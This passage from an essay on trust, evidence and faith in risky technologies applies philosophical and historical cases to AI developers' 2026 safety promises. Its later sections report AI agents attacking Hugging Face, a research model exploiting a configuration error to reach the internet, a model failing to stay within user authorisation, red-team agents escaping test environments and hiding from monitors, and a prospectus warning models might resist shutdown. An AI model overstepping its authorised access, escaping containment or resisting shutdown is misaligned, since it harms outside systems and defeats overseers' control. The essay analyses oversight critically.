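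OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is often critical of AI companies, welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the planned investigations were valuable, though he agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Six weeks with some access is better than none, and METR can set its own priorities within its study of OpenAI's largest training run of one type. But an official should judge the programme by its terms rather than by the earlier promise.

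Employees' fear of dismissal is a further concern. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

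The companies also choose who evaluates them. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may reflect well on Goodfire, but a regulator would not normally let a bank choose its inspector from among companies the bank might buy.

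### The White House accord

In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to CNBC, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they would see, or who they would report to. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with either a strict audit or a very limited one.

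The accord does give critics a public promise to hold companies to, and it may encourage companies that would otherwise have done nothing. But a weak promise can displace a stronger one. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked its new programme to the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but fall short of the pledge.

Coleman's rule suggests that signing such a promise should raise an agency's estimate of *p* only if a company that intended to behave badly would have been less willing to sign. When a promise is vague and breaking it carries no penalty, both careful and careless companies lose little by signing it.

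### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages concern risks. The company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them.

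A prospectus deserves more weight than a press release, because investors can sue over serious omissions and false statements. But the same threat encourages a company to list every danger it can think of, since investors will struggle to sue over a loss it warned them about. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how likely the company thinks each danger is. The rocket and AI company SpaceX gave 38 pages of its filing to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

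The prospectus also includes a letter to future shareholders, in which Anthropic's founders say they created the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. They present the sale of shares as a step towards reducing those dangers. If less careful rivals would build the same technology anyway, a well-funded careful company could make the world safer. But that depends on Anthropic remaining careful when caution would hurt its business, which a prospectus cannot establish.

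Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can run the company indefinitely through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anyone whose confidence in Anthropic rests on the trust should therefore ask how it would fare in a dispute with the founders. OpenAI's board also looked powerful, but it proved weaker than it looked when it used its power.

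Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. Investors receive a legal document describing their possible losses and can decline to buy the shares. People who might lose a job or be harmed in an AI accident have neither protection. A public prospectus would help most if false statements in it carried a penalty.

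### Questions to ask before trusting a developer

An official should begin by asking what the developer is trusted to do. "We trust this company" is too broad to test, but "We trust this company to tell us within a day if a model gets out of its test environment" specifies a task and a standard. A company could deserve trust on that task but not on forecasting its product's effects on employment, because it may have no special ability to do so.

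The official also needs to know what incentive the developer has to report honestly. A company preparing to sell shares may gain from reporting progress and lose from reporting an accident. If the company would lose a lot by being honest, the official needs more than its word. A fine for concealment can help, as long as the company is likely to be caught.

The answer to "checked by whom?" should include who chose the evaluators, who pays them, what they could not see and whether they can publish an unwelcome finding. It should also say roughly how many false assurances they would catch, which can be tested by planting known faults and counting how many they find. If nobody has tested this, a clean report may justify only a small increase in confidence.

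Finally, the official should ask what remedy there will be if the developer breaks its word. Withdrawing trust is enough when a babysitter arrives late, but it does little for people a technology has already harmed. They may need compensation, and the official may need legal power to suspend the product. The local board that Slovic asked his students to imagine would have had a similar power over the nuclear plant, so it could have acted on a broken promise without first persuading the managers.

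## Judge when acting on faith is reasonable

An official who has checked a developer's promises as far as possible may still have to decide without knowing whether the technology is safe. Investors and engineers are often in the same position. Those who go ahead without seeking more evidence are acting on faith. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be reasonable, and two essays from the late nineteenth century still set out much of the dispute.

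### Clifford's ship and James's leap

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, so the owner has doubts about it. But an overhaul would be expensive, and he tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

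Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". But he accepted that people must often act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to believe, partly because acting can produce the missing evidence. His rule would therefore allow a trial voyage with a willing crew, provided the owner did not pretend to know the ship was sound.

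The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He thought people may let their hopes decide what they believe when evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is

- **live**, meaning that the person finds both possibilities believable;
- **forced**, meaning that putting off the choice amounts to making it; and
- **momentous**, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high, or the decision is hard to reverse.

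James argued that Clifford's rule also depends on a preference, since it treats being wrong as worse than missing a truth. He added that believing something can help make it true. Someone who assumes a new acquaintance likes them will be friendlier, and may become likeable as a result. In an earlier essay, he described a climber who can escape from a mountainside only by a dangerous leap. Confidence makes the climber more likely to succeed.

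James's conditions would not excuse the shipowner. An inspection could have settled whether the ship was sound, and the owner did not have to choose between sailing that day and never sailing. Officials who hear that they must approve a technology now or lose it forever should check whether the choice is forced, since they can often ask for a test or a smaller release.

Belief can also help make some claims true, but not others. Confidence in an AI company can attract the money and staff it needs to succeed, much as confidence helps the climber. But confidence that its product is safe doesn't make it safe, and may make an accident more likely if people stop checking.

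### Faith as a commitment to act

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) argues that a person has faith in a claim if they take a risk on it and would rather commit to the risky act now than look at more evidence first. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin tells him hers only after asking a third person about Dan and hearing that he is reliable. Only Ann acts on faith, because she chooses to tell Dan without checking further.

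Buchak thinks people can have faith without exaggerating their confidence. If faith meant acting as though the claim were certain, a believer should be willing to risk a million dollars to win a penny. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), a letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, she wrote that people should not "manufacture high credences when the evidence doesn't yield them" (a credence is a degree of belief). Her account is therefore compatible with most of what Clifford wanted. His shipowner fails her test because he talked himself into his confidence.

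### Why free evidence usually helps

The main objection to faith of this kind is a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers a person's expected utility. Looking is better on average if the evidence could change the decision and makes no difference if it couldn't. The theorem assumes that the person will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

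In Buchak's example, a risky act is worth 10 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, while the safe alternative is worth 1 either way. If telling Dan a secret has these payoffs and Ann is 90% confident he will keep it, telling him has an expected value of 9. If she could first find out for certain whether he would keep it, she would tell him in nine cases out of ten and stay silent in the other, which raises the expected value to 9.1.

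So even perfect information is worth only 0.1 to Ann. If the delay reduced the value of telling Dan from 10 to less than about 9.89, she would do better to tell him straight away. Buchak concludes that faith can be rational, or even required, when delay would lose enough value. Faith is more likely to be rational when the person is already confident and when any evidence against the claim would be weak, because weak evidence could wrongly dissuade them from acting.

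The agency from the earlier examples has far more reason than Ann to seek evidence before acting, even if it is equally confident, when being wrong could be disastrous. Suppose it is 90% sure that its technology is a boon, worth 100 if fully released, and thinks there is a 10% chance that full release would be a disaster, worth −400. Full release has an expected value of 50, slightly above the 48 for staged release. If the agency could learn the truth first, its expected value would be 90. It should therefore wait for a conclusive test unless the delay would destroy more than about 44% of the gains.

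Buchak notes that confidence based on a large body of evidence is usually harder to overturn with one more test. That favours faith in a bridge design that engineers have used for decades over faith in a new kind of AI. Under her condition about weak evidence, a developer that allows only superficial tests could also make it seem more reasonable to go ahead without testing, because any bad result would be less conclusive. A regulator should respond by demanding better tests.

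### When a cautious person declines free evidence

Buchak also argues that people can sometimes rationally refuse evidence that costs nothing. Her argument depends on her view that people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, one option pays 5 for certain and the other pays 0 or 10 on a coin toss. Both have an expected value of 5, but Buchak thinks it can be rational to prefer the certain 5.

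Buchak's theory starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement. As Armendt explains in *On Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's theory modifies this probability with a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If a cautious person's function squares the probability, the coin toss is worth 0.5² × 10, or 2.5.

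Suppose Ann is cautious in this way and can ask a third person about Dan for free. The numbers here are invented to illustrate Buchak's argument, which she makes in words. Of 1,000 friends like Dan, 900 would keep the secret and 100 would not. The third person would warn Ann against 36 of the 900 trustworthy friends and 80 of the 100 untrustworthy ones. So if the third person warns Ann against a friend, there is a 31% chance (36 out of 116) that the friend is trustworthy.

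| What Ann does | Ordinary expected value | Value if Ann squares the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the secret after a warning | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| Stays silent after a warning | 1 | 1 |
| Commits to telling without asking | 9 | 8.1 |
| Asks, and stays silent if warned | 8.76 | 7.68 |

Someone who maximised expected value would tell the secret even after a warning, so asking would be pointless but harmless. Ann, who is more cautious, would stay silent after a warning. She can see before asking that her silence would often lose her a good friend's help, so she prefers to commit without asking.

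This is a real but narrow exception to the claim that more information is always better. With these payoffs, Ann has reason to avoid only those warnings that a person maximising expected value would ignore. If the third person hardly ever warned her about trustworthy friends, she would want to ask. Asking would also do no harm if she could reliably stick to her original plan, but she expects a warning to make her more cautious than she now thinks she should be.

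Critics can also reject Buchak's view of caution because each choice is only one in a very long sequence, an objection Wilkinson (2022) discusses in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* Over thousands of choices, good and bad luck tend to balance out, so a cautious person may have little reason to depart from maximizing expected value. The objection is stronger for everyday choices like Ann's than for the release of a transformative technology, which may happen only once.

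But someone who uses caution to justify refusing evidence has to apply the same caution to the act. If the agency squares its probabilities, the value of full release falls from 50 to 5, while the value of staged release falls only from 48 to about 37. The agency would then have a strong reason not to release the technology fully.

Buchak's standard of rationality is consistency, which a person who believes that aliens abducted him could meet. She notes that a further standard, reasonableness, rules out such a belief, but she does not try to settle whether faith is reasonable in that sense. An official acting for the public has to meet both standards and show other people why the initial confidence was justified.

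### How people become convinced enough to act

Few people do these calculations before founding a company or building a power station. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes attributed many such decisions to "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act. He thought enterprise would fade if people relied only on calculation, because they know too little about the distant future. He wrote that entrepreneurs put aside the thought of eventual loss as healthy people put aside the thought of death.

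In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argues that investors, managers and customers act on shared pictures of a future that nobody can know, which helps them coordinate. For example, a chip maker builds a factory because it imagines demand from data centres, whose owners imagine demand from businesses. People therefore have reasons to promote the pictures that suit them. A shared picture can help bring about the future it describes, but it can also lead everyone to make the same mistake.

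Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023) suggest in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that people facing deep uncertainty look for a story that explains the situation and feels right. They use it to imagine what would happen if they acted, usually picturing just one future for each option, and choose according to how that future makes them feel. Sharing the story helps them win support and keep going.

Part of the evidence comes from *Fund Management*, in which Tuckett and Taffler (2012) analysed in-depth interviews with 52 managers of share funds, some of whom chose shares mainly with computer models. The managers worked in the United States, Britain, France and Asia, according to Warwick Business School's *Richard Taffler tells WSJ how fund managers harness emotion*. They used stories to convince themselves about a share, and some talked about shares almost as if the shares were lovers.

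*The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017) lists 11 rules that the managers used to find opportunities. One was to look for companies whose shares had fallen because of exaggerated rumours. A manager called Tristan Cooper in the paper applied this rule to a construction company worth about €2 billion. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities that led to a loss of about €60 million. Cooper analysed the figures, visited the finance director, found his explanation convincing and bought the shares.

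Six months later the company disclosed a second irregularity. Cooper held on at first, partly because he trusted the finance director and thought he was smarter than everyone else. Then he saw other investors selling and sold when the price was down about 14%. The shares later recovered and did extremely well.

Cooper regretted selling, and Tuckett and Nikolic say his original view was correct. But the recovery doesn't show that selling was unreasonable. The second loss was small for such a large company, but it was evidence that the finance director's explanation, which Cooper had relied on, had been wrong or incomplete. The fact that other people were selling was a weaker reason, unless he thought they knew something he didn't.

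These interviews are good evidence that experienced investors explain their decisions through stories. They don't show that conviction improves returns. Showing that would require comparing managers who had more conviction with managers who had less. Tuckett and Nikolic use the interviews to describe the managers' work, and say that the interviews do not validate the theory.

Other researchers doubt that people need a single story. *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023) argues that people keep several stories in mind throughout a decision, and that this helps them adapt. The two views may apply to different stages of a decision. A manager can compare several stories before buying a share and still need to settle on one to keep the share through a bad month.

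### Techno-optimism and inevitability

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a story of this kind about technology in general. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is mostly short statements that begin "We believe". It claims that technology can solve any material problem, and lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. It also says that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder".

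Andreessen does offer evidence, mainly that past inventions relieved hunger, cold, darkness and disease. That record is a good reason to expect new technologies to be useful on average, but a weaker reason to think a particular one is safe. Clifford's shipowner made the mistake of judging safety by past success when he relied on his ship's earlier voyages. The claim about preventable deaths is also a forecast. It could be right, but supporting it requires estimates of how many lives AI would save and how many deaths it might cause. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he also has a financial interest in people accepting the claim.

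A manifesto can still have a useful purpose, since people rarely attempt difficult projects without some confidence that they will succeed. Cowen's appeal to a civilisation's self-confidence in facing greater intelligence has a similar purpose. But confidence helps most with problems that effort can solve, and deciding whether a project should go ahead may not be one of them.

Supporters of AI often go further and say that advanced AI is inevitable. That could mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will do so soon, or that nothing anyone does can affect when and how it arrives. Only the last claim would make caution pointless, and it is the hardest to defend. People could still influence the timing and the safeguards, as they could with the upheaval that Cowen thinks is coming anyway.

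The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can help make itself true, as James said some beliefs do. If each government thinks its rivals will build advanced AI whatever happens, none will bother to negotiate, and the resulting race will seem to confirm their belief. However, a government that wrongly expects its rivals to hold back may be the only one that does. Anyone who calls advanced AI inevitable should therefore say which decisions they treat as fixed, and why the people making them could not choose differently.

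### What the investment in AI shows

Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips before anyone knows how much profit advanced AI will make. The spending alone doesn't show that the companies are acting on blind faith, as critics may think, or that well-informed people expect AI to succeed, as supporters may think.

A calculated bet can look reckless from outside. Suppose a company would waste 50 if it built data centres that nobody needed, and lose 200 if it failed to build them and its rivals took the customers. It should build if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 20%. A company that puts the chance at 30% would therefore be right to invest, even though it thinks it will probably waste its money.

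In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was much greater than the risk of spending too much, and that Alphabet could use spare equipment for other purposes. His argument is about costs and probabilities, though it also reflects a fear of being left behind.

The fear may be rational for each company and still lead to too much investment overall. Suppose rivals would gain 150 of the 200 that the company would lose by not building. Society would then lose only 50, so building would be worthwhile for society only if the chance of strong demand was above 50%. The company's willingness to build at a 20% chance is therefore poor evidence that the public would benefit.

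The investment may also involve faith in Buchak's sense, which can be rational. Data centres and power supplies take years to build, so a company that waits to see the demand may be too late to meet it, and its managers may sensibly prefer to commit first. Whether that is reasonable depends on how confident they already are, how much they would lose by waiting, and what they could learn by starting smaller.

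The best way to tell a calculated bet from an unconditional commitment is to see what investors do after bad news. A company making a calculated bet will often build in stages, keep the right to cancel orders, and cut its plans if customers don't appear. AI companies' revenues have grown faster than many forecasters expected in recent years, so there is little evidence of how their investors respond to bad news. Investors who keep spending after good news may be following the evidence, or may have been willing to continue regardless.

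### Staking other people's money and lives

Most of James's examples involve people who risk their own lives or friendships, while Clifford's shipowner risks the lives of his emigrant passengers. This difference explains much of why both arguments seem persuasive. James's climber will suffer if his jump fails, whereas the shipowner is insured, and his passengers have not seen the evidence that worried him.

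Fund managers are in between, since they risk their clients' money as well as their own careers. Their clients have agreed to this and can usually withdraw. The people who might be harmed by a dangerous AI system have mostly not agreed to the risk, however much of their own money the founders invest. A founder's willingness to invest a fortune is some evidence of sincerity, but the shipowner's sincerity did not justify the risk he imposed on others.

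Taking risks for others without more evidence is sometimes reasonable. In one of Buchak's examples, a driver can take ten critically injured patients to hospital in a van that may not start, or one patient in a car that almost certainly will. If there is no time to check the van and those left behind will die, taking the van saves more lives on average as long as its chance of starting is more than one in ten. The driver's faith is reasonable because delay would also harm the patients, and most of them would want the driver to try.

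A developer who claims to be in the same position should be able to show that the people at risk would suffer from waiting and would share in the gains. This may be true of a dying patient offered an experimental drug. It is much harder to show for a technology that would put everyone at risk, because many people are healthy and people disagree about how much risk to accept. The same test applies to officials who hold back a treatment because they are confident that waiting is safer, since they are risking the lives of the people who need it.

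### Signs that commitment has stopped responding to evidence

Some resistance to bad news is useful, because a project that stopped at every setback would never finish. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, uses her account of faith to explain why people persist when evidence turns against them. In her account, they commit to an act, but their beliefs should still follow the evidence. A manager can continue a project after a failed test and admit that success now looks less likely. A manager who says the failure changed nothing, or even that it proves the plan is working, may no longer be treating it as evidence.

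Tuckett and Nikolic distinguish two states of mind. In an "integrated" state, people can tolerate doubt and stay curious about where it comes from, so they can act while taking in unwelcome news. In a "divided" state, they keep conflicting thoughts out of mind and feel only the attraction of the plan. They may seem especially confident because they have stopped considering how they could fail.

This can happen to a whole market. Tuckett and Nikolic describe studies of large collections of text that found the range of topics narrowed before the 2008 financial crisis. In news about Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, words expressing anxiety became rarer relative to words expressing excitement, even after reports that the housing market was in trouble. These studies were exploratory and were done after the crisis, so they don't show that the method could predict the next one. Still, it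 is a bad sign if an organisation's discussions of a risky project become more cheerful as the evidence gets worse.

Detailed analysis doesn't always prevent this. Taffler, Spence and Eshraghi (2017), in *Emotional economic man*, found that calculation can strengthen fund managers' defences against anxiety instead of correcting their biases. A safety team could use a long risk assessment in the same way. One check is how often such assessments have changed a decision. If a company has written fifty and never delayed or altered a product because of one, either its products have been remarkably safe or it writes the assessments for reassurance.

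People may also keep the conclusion and replace the reasons. A company might first justify a project by its profits, then by the need to beat a rival, and finally by the money it has already spent. New reasons can be good, but that money is gone whether or not the project continues. It helps to ask the people in charge whether they would start the project knowing what they know now. If they wouldn't, they need to explain why finishing it is worth the remaining cost and risk.

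## Keep the decision open to correction

People who run a risky project often find it hard to stop, even after admitting that they would not start it again. Stopping is easier if they agreed early what evidence would oblige them to stop, but at that stage they know little about what could go wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Collingridge noted that members of a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, so many businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

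Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding it, but they lacked the power to stop it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Chemists realised only in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators for decades, could damage the ozone layer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, partly because a few companies made most of the gases and could switch to substitutes.

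Because forecasts fail so often, Collingridge advised people to stay able to change course, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up soon and cost little to correct. A power company might build several small stations instead of one giant one, so that it could improve or abandon the design after the first. However, the small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and flexibility doesn't help when the first mistake is permanent.

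### Triggers set in advance

An adaptive plan starts with whatever action makes sense now and specifies in advance which measurable events, called triggers, will require a change of course. The California water agency's adaptive plan worked this way. A promise to "review the position in five years" is weaker because people can keep it without changing anything.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. It also warns that companies may respond to a rule by evading it. A trigger therefore has to be hard to avoid as well as easy to measure.

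| A good trigger | A trigger that fails the test |
|---|---|
| People can observe it before the harm | "We will stop if the organism spreads in the wild" |
| Someone independent measures it | "We will stop if our own managers become concerned" |
| It specifies the action | "We will take appropriate measures" |
| Somebody has the power to take that action | "The safety committee will advise the chief executive to stop" |

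To meet the first test, the trigger has to leave time to respond. Suppose an AI system would become dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a person 64 hours, and that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If testing the system and putting safeguards in place takes eight months, the length will double twice in that time, so the trigger has to be set at 16 hours. If the length doubled every three months, the trigger would have to be about 10 hours.

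A sensitive trigger will also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and a monitor flags 9 of them along with 5% of the safe ones, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real. Pausing at every alarm is still right if a dangerous run would do more than about six and a half times as much harm as a pause. But staff who see five false alarms for every real one will be tempted to ignore them. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen.

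### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He would have used *E. coli*, a bacterium with relatives that live in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

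In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

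About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments would need only good laboratory practice, while the riskiest would need sealed rooms with filtered air. They also proposed biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would depend less on people avoiding mistakes. They wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

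The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned several kinds of experiment. Scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them.

Evidence soon suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a strain that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to these bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest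 level of containment or were exempt.

The scientists began with strict rules, ran an experiment that could have shown the rules were needed, and loosened them when it didn't. But they had not said in advance what evidence would be enough to loosen the rules, so a critic could suspect they did it because they were impatient to get on with their work.

### Who decided, and whether the caution was needless

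The scientists at Asilomar were deciding about risks that everyone would face, and many of them wanted to do the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy praised their concern but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier but excluded questions that much of the public cared about.

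In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, tried another method. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to examine them. After hearing months of evidence from both sides, the panel recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. This is good evidence that the subject wasn't too technical for outsiders, though one panel in a university city doesn't show that the method would work everywhere.

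James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it. He argued that nobody had ever had evidence of danger and that the rules had wasted scientists' time. Berg (2008) defended the meeting in *Asilomar 1975*, arguing in part that scientists earned public trust by raising the problem themselves.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist, so the absence of accidents since then doesn't settle the dispute. In 1974 the experiments could plausibly have done serious harm, nobody had checked whether they would, and scientists could find out more within a few years without doing the riskiest work. The moratorium lasted about seven months for most experiments, which was a short delay in exchange for better information. Watson's objection relies mostly on what people learned later. He has a better case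 against the strictest rules of 1976, which delayed medical research for longer and depended on guesses about which experiments were dangerous.

The rules might have lasted longer if they had been laws. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to regulate the research, but none passed. The NIH could change its guidelines as evidence arrived, whereas Congress would have had to amend a statute.

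### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

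On 12 December 2024, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*, 38 scientists urged that nobody build a mirror organism and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that several of them had seen making one as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Because these scientists were giving up a goal of their own, their warning is more credible than one from people who had always opposed the work.

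Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria attach to them in a similar way. The scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without much resistance, and multiply in soil or water with few natural enemies. At first it could use fewer of the nutrients around it than ordinary bacteria can, but they thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive.

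Nobody could confirm this by observation. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that, according to British scientific advisers, the reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The 38 scientists said that nobody should make mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. That condition may be impossible to meet, because researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, but the most direct evidence about a living mirror bacterium would come from making one.

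The sharpest disagreement is about where to stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life might never be possible, and that rules should not hinder useful research on mirror molecules. The line is hard to draw because some of that research could also bring mirror life closer. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in a cell, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning only complete mirror cells would preserve the research but leave little time to stop someone from taking the last step. If the ban started at mirror ribosomes, there would be more time to respond, but more of the benefits would be lost.

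In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says "pretty much everyone agrees" that mirror life should not be built, but adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might think. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences (kz24.news). In July, RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, arguing that mistakes might be impossible to correct afterwards. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks. By then, proposals included refusing to fund such work and checking orders for the unusual ingredients it would need, though campaigners were still asking for global rules to require this.

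Collingridge's advice to correct mistakes as they appear would not help against an organism that had already spread. Glass says that perfect biological containment does not exist, so even a small trial might be too risky. But the scientists think mirror life is at least ten years away, and most of the expected medical benefit comes from molecules that chemists can make without a living cell, so few people would lose much by giving it up. The scientists' willingness to do so is therefore weak evidence that companies would give up a product already earning billions.

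### What AI developers promised and did

In its safety policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy without that promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

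One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead, and that a promise a company would break is worse than none. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest and a promise to stop matters most. Outsiders would also struggle to check how large Anthropic's lead was.

OpenAI did stop some of its work later that year.

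| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | Paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
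| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | The company judged that it met its standards |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to the security work. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The September incident came about three weeks after that, so the first overhaul had left at least one serious gap.

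These pauses were real, but no well-designed trigger prompted them. The August one came after the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, just as Astra seemed to be reaching the document's highest level for hacking ability. New evidence can be a good reason to rewrite a rule, but if a company can rewrite its trigger when the trigger is about to go off, outsiders have to trust the company's motives.

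One of the new rules comes closer to a proper trigger because it specifies an action and makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. However, OpenAI's own staff decide whether the alarm is false, and half an hour may be too long for software that acts in seconds.

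Before resuming model training in October, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training, saying it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Attacking the safeguards tested them much better than reading a description would have, but OpenAI itself chose the test, judged the result and decided to restart.

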